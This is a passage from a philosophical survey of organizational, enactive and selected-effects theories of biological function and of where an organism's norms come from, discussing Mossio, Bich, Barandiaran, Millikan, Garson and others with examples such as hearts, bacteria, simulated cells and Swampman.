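We would say that eyes have a function, as hearts do, even though people can live without sight. Mossio and colleagues therefore distinguish a class of systems from the different ways its members can maintain themselves. A *regime of self-maintenance* is any specific organization that a member of the class can adopt without ceasing to exist or leaving the class. Every human regime requires a heart to circulate blood. Many also depend on sight for finding food and moving around, and someone who loses their sight has to shift to a regime in which they do these things in other ways. The eyes meet C1 because the sighted regime could not exist without them, even though the person could.

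A trait can also have several functions across different regimes. Its *primary function* is its contribution within the most basic regime that produces and maintains it, and any contribution that belongs only to a more complex regime is a *secondary function*. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and it may have the secondary function of holding up spectacles in a regime that includes opticians. The sound of the heart, which philosophers often cite as an effect that is not a function, may also have a secondary function, because it can help a doctor make a diagnosis that keeps the patient alive, and the patient's body then maintains the heart.

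Mossio and colleagues accept this result, but many people will find it too generous, as critics such as Justin Garson have argued. C1 and C2 allow it because they require a loop of dependence without limiting how long the loop is or what it passes through. The later requirement that dependence be direct would probably exclude the doctor, but as we saw, it might also exclude the intestine. The account has the opposite problem with reproductive organs, which do little to maintain the animal that has them.

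Mossio and colleagues say that what counts as a basic regime depends on the context in which we define the class of systems, but isn't arbitrary within a given context. This works reasonably well for the heart, which every human regime needs, but less well for the eyes of a woman who has been blind from birth and manages perfectly well. Her eyes contribute nothing to her present regime, so relative to that regime they have no function and can't be dysfunctional. They are dysfunctional only relative to a regime she has never been in, and we can treat that regime as the relevant one only by looking beyond her to other people.

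Indispensable organs raise a further problem. Mossio and colleagues identify a class by a minimal set of processes and constraints that all its members have. Suppose pumping blood is in the minimal set for human beings. Taken strictly, a patient whose heart has stopped pumping is then no longer in the class relative to which the heart was dysfunctional. An artificial pump may keep the blood circulating, but the heart still isn't doing it. One could keep the patient in the class by appeal to ancestry, or to the organization the patient had last week. Either reply seems sensible, but then the standard doesn't come only from the system's current organization, which is where Mossio and colleagues want to find it.

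### From conditions of existence to norms

The norms in this account come from closure, and differentiation is needed only for functions. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A self-maintaining system exists only while certain conditions hold.
2. Because of closure, the system's own activity helps to bring about some of these conditions.
3. So it matters to the existence of the system what the system does.
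4. So the system *must* behave in certain ways, in the sense that it would otherwise cease to exist, and this is true whatever any observer thinks.
5. The conditions of existence are therefore the norms of the system's activity.

Mossio and colleagues use the same reasoning against the cybernetic theory of goals, on which a system's goal is the state it returns to after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, and critics have complained that the theory can't distinguish such cases from real goals. On the 2009 account, the goals of a system with closure are the states in which it can exist. The bottom of the bowl isn't a goal in this sense, because the marble would exist just as well on the floor.

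The "must" in step 4 is conditional, and whether it amounts to a norm is a separate question. Even if it does, the step fits hearts better than eyes, because the system ends when a heart stops, while a person whose eyes fail goes on living in a different regime. A tadpole also changes regime when it loses its gills and tail, but nothing has gone wrong with it. We need some way of comparing regimes to count blindness as a failure and metamorphosis as a success. It is hard to see how the conditions of existence could provide one, since the system survives in both cases. Christensen and Bickhard suggest that a dysfunction narrows the range of circumstances an animal can survive, which might help.

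### What happened to the flame

In 2009 Mossio and colleagues used "closure" for any loop in which a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes beneath it sustain each other. Besides the flame, their main example is a layer of liquid heated from below. When the bottom is hot enough, the molecules stop moving at random and begin to circulate in hexagonal cells, with neighbouring cells turning in opposite directions. The moving molecules make up the cell, and the cell determines which way they turn. Flames and convection cells therefore had closure, and with it norms, but no functions. Mossio and colleagues similarly allowed that the water cycle might maintain itself but denied that it was differentiated.

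They then tied closure to constraints. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) argued that when parts stand in certain relations, the whole they form has causal powers that the parts don't have separately, and that in living things these powers act as constraints. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014, in print 2017) applied this to purpose, arguing that a causal circle isn't enough because a system with a purpose has to determine itself by constraining itself. In organisms this takes the form of closure, which now means a network of mutually dependent constraints. Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book, *Biological Autonomy*, uses the same notion.

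In this stricter sense the flame has no closure, because it contains at most one constraint, its own overall pattern. The water cycle has no closure either, since clouds and rain are inputs rather than constraints. C3 becomes nearly redundant, because constraints that depend on one another usually contribute in different ways. But Mossio and Bich left open whether flames and convection cells have some simpler kind of self-determination, and so perhaps a purpose. They allowed that ecosystems might have closure, but thought it highly unlikely outside biology.

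### Regulation

A closed network of constraints can absorb some disturbances without a part dedicated to handling them. In the chemoton, the chemist Tibor Gánti's model of a minimal cell, three chemical cycles feed one another: a metabolism, a molecule that serves as a template for its own copying, and a membrane. If food becomes scarce, one cycle slows and the others slow with it, so the whole system settles into a new balance. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, call this *dynamic stability*. The response spreads through the whole network, and they argue that it gets slower and less reliable as networks grow.

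They reserve the word *regulation* for a second layer of control, in which a dedicated subsystem acts on the basic network. The basic network is the set of constraints that produce and maintain the cell's components. A subsystem R regulates it if

- the basic network produces R,
- R works at its own rate, so that its operation doesn't depend directly on how fast the network is making it,
- a specific change inside or outside the cell sets R off, and not a change in the amount of R,
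- R shifts the network from one way of running to another, and
- the new way of running copes with the changed conditions.

The bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these requirements. Receptors on its surface respond to changes in the surrounding chemicals. When they become active, a protein called CheY gains a phosphate group, detaches from the receptor and attaches to the motor that drives the flagella, the bacterium's rotating tails. The motor reverses and the bacterium tumbles. Metabolism supplies the energy for all this and replaces the proteins as they decay, but it doesn't determine which way the motor turns. The direction depends on how many CheY molecules carry a phosphate group, and the cell can change that number without making more CheY.

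Many biologists would also count feedback as regulation. Commonly, the final product of a chain of reactions binds to an enzyme near the start of the chain and slows it down, so the more product there is, the less the cell makes. Bich and colleagues classify this as dynamic stability rather than regulation, though they admit it is a borderline case. The enzyme is part of the chain it slows, and its activity depends directly on the concentration of the product, without a separate controller.

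In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) makes regulation central to the theory, where it had been an addition. He criticizes the paper he wrote with Mossio for treating purpose as all or nothing. On that view, a system either maintains itself and so achieves its goal, or dies. This leaves little room for mistakes, and it describes cells poorly, because they don't run all their processes all the time. A cell makes a given protein when it needs it, and breaks down glucose when its energy is low. In Bich's terms, closure explains how the cell *has* a goal, and regulation explains how the cell *pursues* it. Because regulation lets a cell choose between activities, the cell can choose the wrong one and then correct itself.

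This fills a gap in the 2009 account, which allows for a person or animal to shift from one regime to another but doesn't explain how the shift happens. Bich also concludes that a flame has no purpose at all, because it has at most one constraint and so nothing that could regulate it. He thinks ecosystems probably lack regulation too, but leaves open whether one could have it.

I doubt that the convenient conclusion about the flame follows from the original argument. That argument grounded purpose in the fact that a system's activity helps maintain the conditions for its own existence, which is also true of a flame. If that fact is enough for having a goal, the flame has one, even if it has no means of pursuing it. If it isn't enough, we need to know what regulation adds that turns a circle of causes into a goal. Bich replies that in organisms having a goal and pursuing it are inseparable,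 because a closed network could not keep running without regulation. This may well be true of living cells, but it doesn't show that the same holds for simpler systems, and Gánti's chemoton is at least a coherent description of a network that has closure without regulation.

### Differences from Bickhard

Bickhard and Mossio's group agree that self-maintenance is the source of norms, and by 2015 they were using the same bacterium as an example. They differ first on what can have a function. Bickhard holds that a flame's heat serves a function for the flame, while Mossio and colleagues hold that it has none. In the group's later work, functions belong to constraints, which act on processes.

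Mossio, Saborido and Moreno also draw the boundary of the system differently. Christensen and Bickhard look for cohesion, which led them to count species and cities as autonomous. Under closure, a constraint belongs to the system only if it depends on other constraints in the set and others depend on it. This test is more definite, and it clearly excludes the chemist's pumps, which maintain the mixture in the vessel but do not depend on it. For crabgrass, we would have to find out whether a living runner at one end of the field still helps to maintain anything at the other, which may be true in some fields and not in others.

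Both theories need a way to recognize a damaged kidney as a kidney before it can be classed as malfunctioning. Mossio and colleagues also need a way to recognize the patient as a member of the relevant class of systems. This lets them say that a patient who lives on an artificial pump has a dysfunctional heart, even though the pump is useful and the patient's cells are getting everything they need.

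## Barandiaran and Di Paolo: norms from viability and from habits

A damaged heart can pump badly for years before it kills an animal, and the animal maintains itself throughout. A theory based only on whether a system maintains itself therefore explains little about how well the system is doing. The philosophers Ezequiel Di Paolo and Xabier Barandiaran have tried to explain how a system can do better or worse while still maintaining itself. Both belong to the *enactive* tradition, which grew out of Varela's work and holds that minds arise from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Barandiaran also argues that habits can maintain themselves much as bodies do, which would make metabolism only one source of norms.

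### Better and worse while still alive

A starving cell and a well-fed one both produce themselves, so the theory of autopoiesis gives no reason to say that the starving cell is doing worse. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) find a similar problem in a view that many modellers have taken from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who described survival as keeping certain "essential variables", such as temperature, within limits. Suppose that above 57°C a cell's reactions produce waste faster than the cell can release it, and the cell bursts. On this view, the cell's only norm is to stay below 57°C. It breaks that norm only by dying, so it can never fail and then recover.

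In 2005 Di Paolo proposed that organisms need *adaptivity* as well as self-production. In the definition that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, an adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. When it gets close enough to the limit of viability,

- it distinguishes tendencies that carry it towards the limit from tendencies that carry it away, and acts on the difference, and
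- it turns the tendencies towards the limit into tendencies away from it, or at least moves them in that direction, and so avoids crossing the limit.

With adaptivity, the direction of change matters as well as the state. A cell at 56°C is in danger if it is warming up but not if it is cooling, and the warming cell can correct this by swimming to cooler water. Adaptivity resembles what Bich and colleagues call regulation, though Di Paolo's definition doesn't require a dedicated subsystem. Barandiaran and Egbert accept the idea but object that the definition can't be used to measure adaptivity, because it doesn't specify how close is close enough or how to calculate a tendency.

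### The normative field

Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, sorts the states in which an organism is alive into three regions. In a *viable* state, the organism would stay alive if conditions remained as they are. In a *precarious* state, it will die unless something changes. In a *terminal* state, no change can save it. For every precarious state there is a smallest steady change that would keep the organism from dying, and these minimum changes together make up the *normative field*. For example, someone who has missed several meals has to start eating at some minimum rate to survive, and that rate rises as starvation approaches.

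Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient's blood sugar is 80 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 1 every minute, because the tissues take up sugar faster than the liver releases it. Below 50, the patient cannot be saved. One unit of liver output adds 1 milligram per decilitre each minute. If output rises steadily by one unit over the next hour, the fall slows from 1 a minute to zero. The average fall over that hour is half a milligram per decilitre a minute, so blood sugar drops by 30 and stops falling at 50. If output rose more slowly, blood sugar would fall below 50. More generally, if blood sugar is falling at rate *d* and is still *m* above the danger point, the liver's output must rise at a rate of at least *d*²/2*m*. Here that is 1/60 of a unit per minute, or one unit an hour.

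Barandiaran judges a trait by how its effects compare with this requirement.

| Liver's output | What happens to blood sugar | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| rises by 1.2 units an hour | falls to 55, then recovers | functional |
| rises by 0.5 units an hour | reaches 50 after about 35 minutes | subfunctional: right direction, too slow |
| falls by 0.5 units an hour | reaches 50 after about 27 minutes | malfunctional: wrong direction |
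| does not change | reaches 50 after 30 minutes | nonfunctional: no effect when one is needed |

A liver that raised and lowered its output at random would also be malfunctional, because its effects wouldn't correlate with what the body needs. Barandiaran uses "malfunction" more narrowly than usual, and calls all three failures dysfunctions. He defines proper functioning as having effects that correlate positively with the field. Taken literally, this would count the subfunctional liver as functioning properly, since its output is rising as it should. The definition also has to include the required speed, as he assumes in his own examples.

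The same response can be adequate in one state and inadequate in another. If blood sugar has already dropped to 65 and is still falling by 1 a minute, the liver's output must rise by two units an hour, so a rise of 1.2 is no longer enough. If blood sugar is steady at a safe level, constant output from the liver is adequate.

Barandiaran developed this account to oppose one in Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book. They hold that a part malfunctions when a regulatory mechanism shifts the organism into a new regime and the part fails to follow. Their example is a coronary artery that can't widen enough when someone in danger starts to run. Barandiaran objects that their account leaves out an artery that already restricts blood flow at rest. It also leaves out a nervous system that never triggers the response to danger, unless some higher mechanism regulates the nervous system. He adds that most regulation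 works by degrees, as when hormones speed up the heart a little, and doesn't switch the body between regimes. The normative field handles all these cases with a single kind of norm.

The field shows that the supply of sugar is too low, but not which part is at fault. Barandiaran suggests finding it by working backwards. If a cell is short of food, we ask whether its membrane could take in more without exceeding its physical limits. If it could, the membrane is at fault. If the membrane is already working at its maximum, the cell is failing to swim to where there is more food. The search may have to go further back, since the membrane's channels may be blocked because the cell lacks the enzyme that normally clears them.

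Compensation makes this harder. When one kidney fails, the other filters more blood, so the blood stays clean and nothing may seem wrong. Barandiaran replies that the extra work eventually scars the remaining kidney, which shows that the rest of the body presupposes two. This reply would fail if a spare part could take over for a lifetime without strain. He could still point to the gap in the body and the arteries that serve the failed kidney, but it is less clear why those should set a norm.

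The field also sets no norm for organisms in the viable region, where no change is required. A cell with ample reserves and a cell just inside the boundary are doing equally well by this standard, so the account distinguishes better from worse only among organisms that are on course to die. A person who goes blind may be no worse off on this account, because they may stay viable throughout. Barandiaran concedes that some illnesses are better described as shrinking the viable or precarious region than as a failure to follow the field. This description requires a baseline, as does Christensen and Bickhard's similar suggestion about mild dysfunction.

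### A simulated cell that swims towards food

Barandiaran and Egbert built a very simple model to show where a normative field could come from. *A* is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism, and *F* is the concentration of food. Two molecules of *A* can turn one of *F* into a third *A*, the same reaction can run backwards, and *A* steadily decays. With the rates they chose, this gives

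d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*.

When *F* is below about 1.1, the cell can't replace its chemicals as fast as they decay, and *A* falls to zero however high it starts. When *F* is 1.4, a cell that starts with *A* above 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 dies. This limit of viability follows from the reaction rates, not from a value written into the model, and it changes with the food supply. When *F* is 2, the equation gives a limit of about 1.09.

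They then placed the cell in a two-dimensional space with a peak of food in the middle and let it swim and tumble like Bickhard's bacterium, adding random error to its measurements of the food. Three cells started at different distances from the peak and ran for 500 steps. One began in the precarious region, strayed from the food, reached the viable region, left it and came back. A second also survived. The third moved slightly away from the food, then headed towards it too slowly to avoid the terminal region. These runs show possible outcomes but don't measure how often each occurs.

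The cell that died was still following the norm, since its swimming had the right effect on *F*. Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following by this correlation, separately from survival. They also tried a cell that always moves directly up the food gradient. It survived from many states in which a motionless cell would have died, and they call these states the *adaptive region*. From the remaining precarious states, the *futile region*, it died even though it always moved the right way.

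The cell's swimming depends on *F* but not on *A*, so a starving cell swims exactly as a well-fed one does. The rule happens to benefit the cell because more food is always good in this model. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a system follows its norms "blindly", and doubt that this is enough for agency. They propose making the swimming depend on *A* as well, and note that some real bacteria adjust their movements to their metabolism. They also grant that a single reaction may not be enough to make up an individual. The model only describes a cell that depends on its own activity, and the computer running it keeps going when *A* reaches zero.

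A norm in this model is a fact about what would happen under various conditions, and Barandiaran and Egbert deny that it causes anything. Barandiaran likewise holds that actually fulfilling a function has effects, but the norm itself does not. Christensen and Bickhard, by contrast, wanted norms to make a causal difference, and they criticized selected-effects accounts because the norms in those accounts make none. Giving up the causal claim seems sensible, but anyone who does so also has to give up that criticism.

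### A tree of beads and an autogen

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), published in *Adaptive Behavior*, examines the difference between having a norm and following it. It argues that behaviour follows a norm only if some present sensitivity to better and worse guides it. Behaviour that helps by luck, or only because past selection favoured it, doesn't qualify. The paper compares Barandiaran and Egbert's autopoietic model with a thermodynamic model and one of Terrence Deacon's.

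The thermodynamic model is a physical experiment in which researchers put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and apply 26,000 volts. In one run, after about forty seconds, the beads linked up into a branching tree that carried the current. Such a tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of energy and changes shape to get round obstacles. Its behaviour tends towards states in which energy dissipates faster, and its persistence, which looks like an attempt to survive, may be a side effect of that tendency. The experimenters also supply the voltage, the oil and the dish, so *The Challenge of Normativity* leaves open whether the tree directs its own behaviour.

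Deacon, an American anthropologist, proposed the *autogen*, a hypothetical system of two molecular processes. In one, catalysts help produce one another, and in the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell, as virus coats do. Either process alone would soon stop, because the catalysts would drift apart and the shell would run short of molecules. In the autogen, the catalysts make shell molecules as a by-product, and the shell keeps the catalysts together. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts can produce more molecules to rebuild it.

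The autogen is close to the mixture of catalysts and membrane that Mossio and colleagues describe, but Deacon requires more of it. He worries that a closed network could be a pattern that only an observer picks out, with no effect on the processes that compose it. In the autogen, each process keeps the other from running down. This mutual constraint holds the whole together and restores it, so the constraint is both the source of the norm and the means of following it.

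*The Challenge of Normativity* finds this promising but too limited. An autogen can put itself back together, but it can't seek out better conditions while it is intact, as even the tree of beads seems to. The paper suggests that a simple organism could follow its norms by *proxy*, responding to something it can detect, such as a concentration of food, that usually rises and falls with its chances of survival. The organism's own self-producing processes have to direct the response for it to count as following a norm. This proposal fits Bickhard's bacterium well. In the sweetened water, the bacterium keeps following the proxy even though it no longer tracks what the bacterium needs. The paper also objects that all these norms concern endurance, so they don't explain how an organism could be doing well when it turns into something different, as a tadpole does.

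### Habits that keep themselves going

A child who looks for a toy in the wrong place makes a mistake that doesn't threaten the child's metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the norm that such mistakes violate in the organization of behaviour. They start from *sensorimotor schemes*, which are repeatable ways of coordinating movement with perception, such as reaching for a cup. Exercising a scheme strengthens the neural connections that support it and often changes the surroundings so that the scheme is easier to repeat. A habit therefore helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence, as a flame does.

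Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Just as one riverbed isn't enough for closure of constraints, they think one habit isn't enough to make a subject. A single habit is more like a parasite, and smoking may be an example. They think a subject requires a web of habits that depend on one another. When I open a fridge, for example, bending forward presupposes that my leg will hold my weight, and opening my hand presupposes that I will grasp the handle. In a 2017 book with Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran, Di Paolo argued that such a web has its own conditions of viability, because exercising any one habit can help or harm the rest.

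In this theory, goals are states towards which this web pulls behaviour. Barandiaran and Rama add requirements about the whole course of an action, because if a goal were simply whatever state a system ends up in, no system could ever fail, and every animal's ultimate goal would be to die. The action has to start in relation to the goal, and the agent has to be able to correct for disturbances or try another route. The agent moves on to something else if it succeeds, and if it fails, it either tries again in a way that is sensitive to the goal or gives up in a way that affects what it does next. For example, someone who wants ginger ale at a party might look in the fridge, then the pantry, then walk to a shop, whereas a washing machine stuck in the same cycle does nothing comparable.

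Barandiaran and Rama test this on the *A-not-B error*, a mistake in infants that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while an infant of eight to twelve months watches, and the infant finds it. The experimenter repeats this at least three times, then hides the toy at B, again in full view. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A. More rounds at A make the error more likely, and infants usually stop making it at around twelve months.

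These infants seem to know where the toy is, since they rarely make the error when they only have to look. They also do better at B if they stand to search after sitting for the earlier rounds. If someone moves them to the opposite side of the table before the toy goes to B, they succeed, apparently because the same movement to the left now takes them to B. Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith in explaining the error by a conflict within the infant's behaviour, in which the memory of earlier movements pulls towards A and the memory of seeing the toy hidden pulls towards B. Barandiaran and Rama call this conflict *incoordination* and take it to be the infant's mistake. After an unsuccessful search, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that the result matters to them.

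This explains well how the error happens, but it is less clear that it explains why the reach is an error. The habit of reaching for A persists only if the infant keeps reaching for A, so to call the reach a mistake we have to give priority to finding the toy. Barandiaran and Rama connect that goal to the maintenance of the whole web, and say that failures can leave traces that might eventually threaten the agent's identity. Missing one toy hardly does that, and they cite research suggesting that such errors may even help infants develop more flexible behaviour. The infant does fail to get what it was reaching for, but the standard seems to come from the goal itself, and its connection to self-maintenance is loose.

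### What a system without a metabolism could have

If habits can be a source of norms, a system doesn't need a metabolism to have norms of its own. It would need a web of habits that depend on one another and last only because the system exercises them. Suppose people supplied a robot with electricity and replaced its worn parts. Its motors would have only derived norms, because the robot would do nothing to maintain the motors. But if its habits formed such a web, it could still act well or badly by a standard that nobody had given it.

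Barandiaran and Rama don't go this far. They describe the web of habits as resting on a living body and contributing to it, and they leave aside how the body's norms carry over into behaviour. One could therefore insist that only a living thing can have the right kind of habits, but this would need a further argument. If habits have norms because they maintain themselves, it shouldn't matter whether neurons or circuits support them. If they have norms only because they belong to something alive, then the norms still come from metabolism, and habits aren't an independent source of them.

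This condition is hard to meet, even though it does not require life. A machine that stores its routines in permanent memory keeps them whether or not it uses them, so using them does nothing to maintain them. Barandiaran and Lola Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents.

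## Rival accounts: functions from selection and from goals

Both Bickhard and Mossio's group needed a way to recognize a kidney that filters nothing as a kidney, and its history seemed the obvious way to do so. Selected-effects theorists go further and hold that history also determines the kidney's function. On their view, a part is supposed to do whatever natural selection favoured earlier parts of its kind for doing. Other philosophers base functions on the organism's goals, rejecting both history and organizational closure as the basis.

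### What selection explains

Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, sketches a definition that she had published in full five years earlier. Roughly, an item A has F as a *proper function* if and only if

1. A is a reproduction, such as a copy, of earlier items that did F partly because of the properties A has copied from them, and A exists because they did F, or
2. A is the product of a device that has F as a proper function and that normally gets F done by producing things like A.

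The first condition covers hearts. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them leave more offspring. The second covers things that have no ancestors. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the mechanism that produces it has the function of hiding the animal, so the pattern has that function too. Millikan calls the pattern's function "derived", but it doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so it isn't a derived norm in the sense used here.

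Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended a similar account on different grounds. Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like the identification of water with H₂O, so it doesn't matter that William Harvey discovered what the heart does without knowing about natural selection. Neander was analysing a concept, but as Amundson and Lauder point out in *Function without purpose* (1994), it was the concept that evolutionary biologists use, so Harvey's ignorance of natural selection doesn't count against her account either.

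Selection solves Wright's puzzle about how an effect can explain its cause. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Justin Garson uses the example of zebra stripes, which biologists think deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones because the flies avoided them, and that is partly why there are striped zebras now. The effect that explains today's stripes occurred earlier, in other zebras. Garson thinks this explains why zebras in general have stripes, but doubts that it explains why any particular zebra has them, which depends on its parents and its development. The organizational account explains why a particular animal's heart hasn't decayed, which is a different question, so one could accept both explanations.

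The selected-effects account also distinguishes functions from lucky benefits well. Suppose tourists pay to see striped animals, and the money protects the zebras. The stripes then help to maintain the zebras that produce them. The same kind of long loop let the sound of the heart count as functional on Mossio and colleagues' account. Garson would say that entertaining tourists isn't a function of the stripes, because it isn't why zebras have them.

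But the account's greatest strength is that it explains malfunction. A part gets its function from its history, so it can have a function that its present state prevents it from performing. A baby's heart that has never pumped properly still descends from hearts that did, so it has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. Millikan argues that other theories are built around things that work and then stretched to cover things that don't. On such theories, a broken can opener may count as a can opener because it resembles working ones, but driftwood can resemble an oar without being one. Or a thing may have a function because typical members of its kind perform it, but perhaps the typical mating display fails to attract a mate.

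The resulting standard is neither intrinsic nor derived. It depends on what happened to the organism's ancestors, so the organism's own organization doesn't determine it, and it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. It is also modest, since Garson calls functions normative only in the sense that a trait can fail to perform its function. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, a defence of the selectionist view of mental representation, Papineau (2022) agrees that selection gives nobody a reason to act. Human knuckles, for example, may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that we ought to hit anyone.

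### Selection within one lifetime

Neurons don't have offspring, so they can't undergo the kind of selection that produced hearts and stripes. But some neurons and synapses last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them new functions. On his *generalized selected-effects theory*, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or its differential retention in a population. *Differential retention* means that some things outlast others. A *population* is a collection of individuals that

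- are of the same type, and
- affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing, because each one's use of some common resource affects the others' ability to use it.

Suppose two synapses need the same scarce chemical to survive, and one gets more of it because it passes on signals from the left eye. If that synapse survives and the other doesn't, passing on those signals becomes its function, even though none of the person's ancestors had that synapse. Learning can also create functions. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, and so keeps crying that way, the piercing cry acquires the function of attracting him.

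The requirement about resources is meant to keep the account from assigning functions to rocks. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson first replied that rocks on a beach don't affect one another's survival, so they aren't a population. Critics then described rocks that do, such as those that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain or grind together in a tumbler. Garson now answers that these rocks damage one another without using a common resource. By contrast, two mice that run for the same food pellet are in the same population, because if one gets the food, the other can't.

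I don't think Garson's new requirement excludes all the rocks. Suppose a beach has a few sheltered cracks, and flat pebbles get wedged in them and survive, keeping other pebbles out in the waves. The cracks are a common resource, and wedging causes the flat pebbles to last longer, so by Garson's definition wedging is a function of their flatness. The traditional theory has a similar problem. Garson mentions an imaginary machine in which smooth ball bearings are more likely to fall into gaps, where the machine copies them. If each gap holds one bearing at a time, his new requirement doesn't exclude this case either. The organizational account excludes both cases, because neither the pebbles nor the bearings maintain a system that maintains them.

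Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, would keep the requirement of reproduction. He suggests that Millikan's second condition may already give functions to synapses, because the brain has evolved mechanisms for keeping useful synapses and pruning the rest. A synapse's function would then depend on what those mechanisms are for. Garson's theory has no such requirement, so it allows a part to acquire a function that harms the organism. Garson accepts, for example, that an antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and also the function of attacking healthy tissue, if that is why the body retained it. He considers such conflicts an interesting consequence of the theory.

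Garson's definition does not mention life. He thinks some social institutions might have functions because they have outlasted others, and training an artificial neural network might also count as selection.

### The accidental duplicate

Millikan devised an example in which randomly drifting molecules form an exact physical copy of you. She accepts that the copy's heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because the resemblance is a coincidence. The heart isn't a reproduction of earlier hearts, and nothing that has a function produced it. In Donald Davidson's better-known version, lightning destroys his body beside a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into his replica, Swampman.

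Christensen and Bickhard conclude that functions are *epiphenomenal* on Millikan's account, meaning that they have no effects. You and the copy are physically identical, so it makes no causal difference that only you have functions. They object to the claim that having a function consists in having a history of natural selection. They accept that distant causes can explain the present, and that natural selection helped to produce your heart.

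Millikan replies that the copy is like fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. Nothing nearly as complex as the copy has ever existed without a history of selection. Present organization is therefore a reliable sign of function, just as litmus paper turning red is a reliable sign of acid, but it isn't what gives something a function. If an organism did come together by chance on some distant planet, we would be wrong to infer functions from its organization, because on her view functions would still depend on a history of selection.

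Papineau reports Peter Schulte's objection to this kind of reply. Being made of H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, which is why we call it the nature of water. But a history of selection can't explain your brain's present abilities in the same way, because Swampman's brain has those abilities without the history. Papineau concedes that we can explain how representations work today without mentioning history, but answers that history still makes them a single natural kind. Millikan argues similarly in *On Swampkinds* (1996). Human beings resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors, so we can study a few people and draw conclusions about the rest. Swampman resembles Davidson only by accident, so no science of human beings covers him.

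Other philosophers doubt that it matters whether Swampman could be real. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, offers a version of the objection that doesn't depend on a fictitious creature. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, suggests that Swampman illustrates how scientists reason and need not be an example of any scientific kind to do so.

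Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, answers the charge of epiphenomenalism more directly. She grants that selected functions lack the relevant causal powers, but argues that physiologists can still use them to explain how bodies work. This seems right to me. Geologists call a rock igneous because of how it formed, and the word is useful even though an exact copy that formed differently would weather the same way. Barandiaran's norms don't cause anything either, so epiphenomenalism is hardly a problem for selectionists alone.

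But part of the objection survives. Suppose your heart and the copy's are both failing. You will both get breathless and die without the same operation. Surely something is going wrong for the copy, and a theory based on ancestry can't explain what. *On Swampkinds* accepts that the copy's organs can work properly or improperly, but only relative to an observer's interests. It adds that if the copy's brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking. The dying copy then has only derived norms, as a stopped clock does. Organizational theorists can reply that the copy's existence depends on its heart regardless of any observer's interests.

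Organizational theorists can't give this reply if they rely on ancestry elsewhere. One way to count a stopped heart as dysfunctional was to group the patient with other human beings by descent. The copy has no ancestors, so a theorist who groups systems this way has to agree with Millikan that the copy's heart has no function.

### Does selection presuppose usefulness?

Christensen and Bickhard also argue that the selected-effects account is inconsistent. Selection favours a new mutation only if the mutation does something useful for the organism. But "useful" is a normative word, since what is useful is good in some way. So norms must have existed before any selection, and selection can't be their original source.

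Whether this works depends on whether we can describe selection without calling anything useful. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, quotes a definition from Marc Artiga on which F is the function of a trait T just in case F was an effect of T and

- individuals reproduced, and their offspring tended to resemble them,
- individuals differed in whether they had a T that did F,
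- those that had one reproduced more successfully than those that didn't, and
- doing F helped to cause this.

"Successfully" here only means having more offspring, so a biologist could check all this by counting offspring and finding out why some animals had more than others. The charge of inconsistency therefore fails. Selectionists can also accept that a new mutation benefits the organism before selection acts on it. Fabian Hundertmark does so in a comment on a blog post by Dong and Piccinini, but denies that every such benefit is a function.

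Selection can't begin without organisms that already hold together and reproduce, and Christensen and Bickhard are right that the selected-effects account doesn't explain how they do so. Rama goes further and argues that there is "no selection without function". On his view, organisms give their traits functions by regulating their dealings with their surroundings, and these functions then affect which traits selection favours. A selectionist can grant that organisms shape selection in this way but deny that their traits had functions before selection acted on them. Organizational theorists would then have to show that what an organism needs to survive is already a norm.

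Christensen and Bickhard's other objection is that the account treats mild short-sightedness as no less dysfunctional than heart failure, since each is a failure to do what selection favoured. One could rank dysfunctions by how strong the selection was, but Christensen and Bickhard reply that this would still measure what mattered to the animal's ancestors, not what matters to the animal now. I agree, but a theory that identifies dysfunctions can leave it to physiologists to say how serious they are.

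### Contributions to an organism's goals

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini defend the *goal-contribution account*, on which a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to the goals of organisms. They list four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A trait's history doesn't matter, so if a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, the trait has a function as soon as it helps the bacterium to survive. But the contribution must be regular. A headache might save someone's life by sending them out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, but this isn't a function of headaches because they don't regularly save people from bombs.

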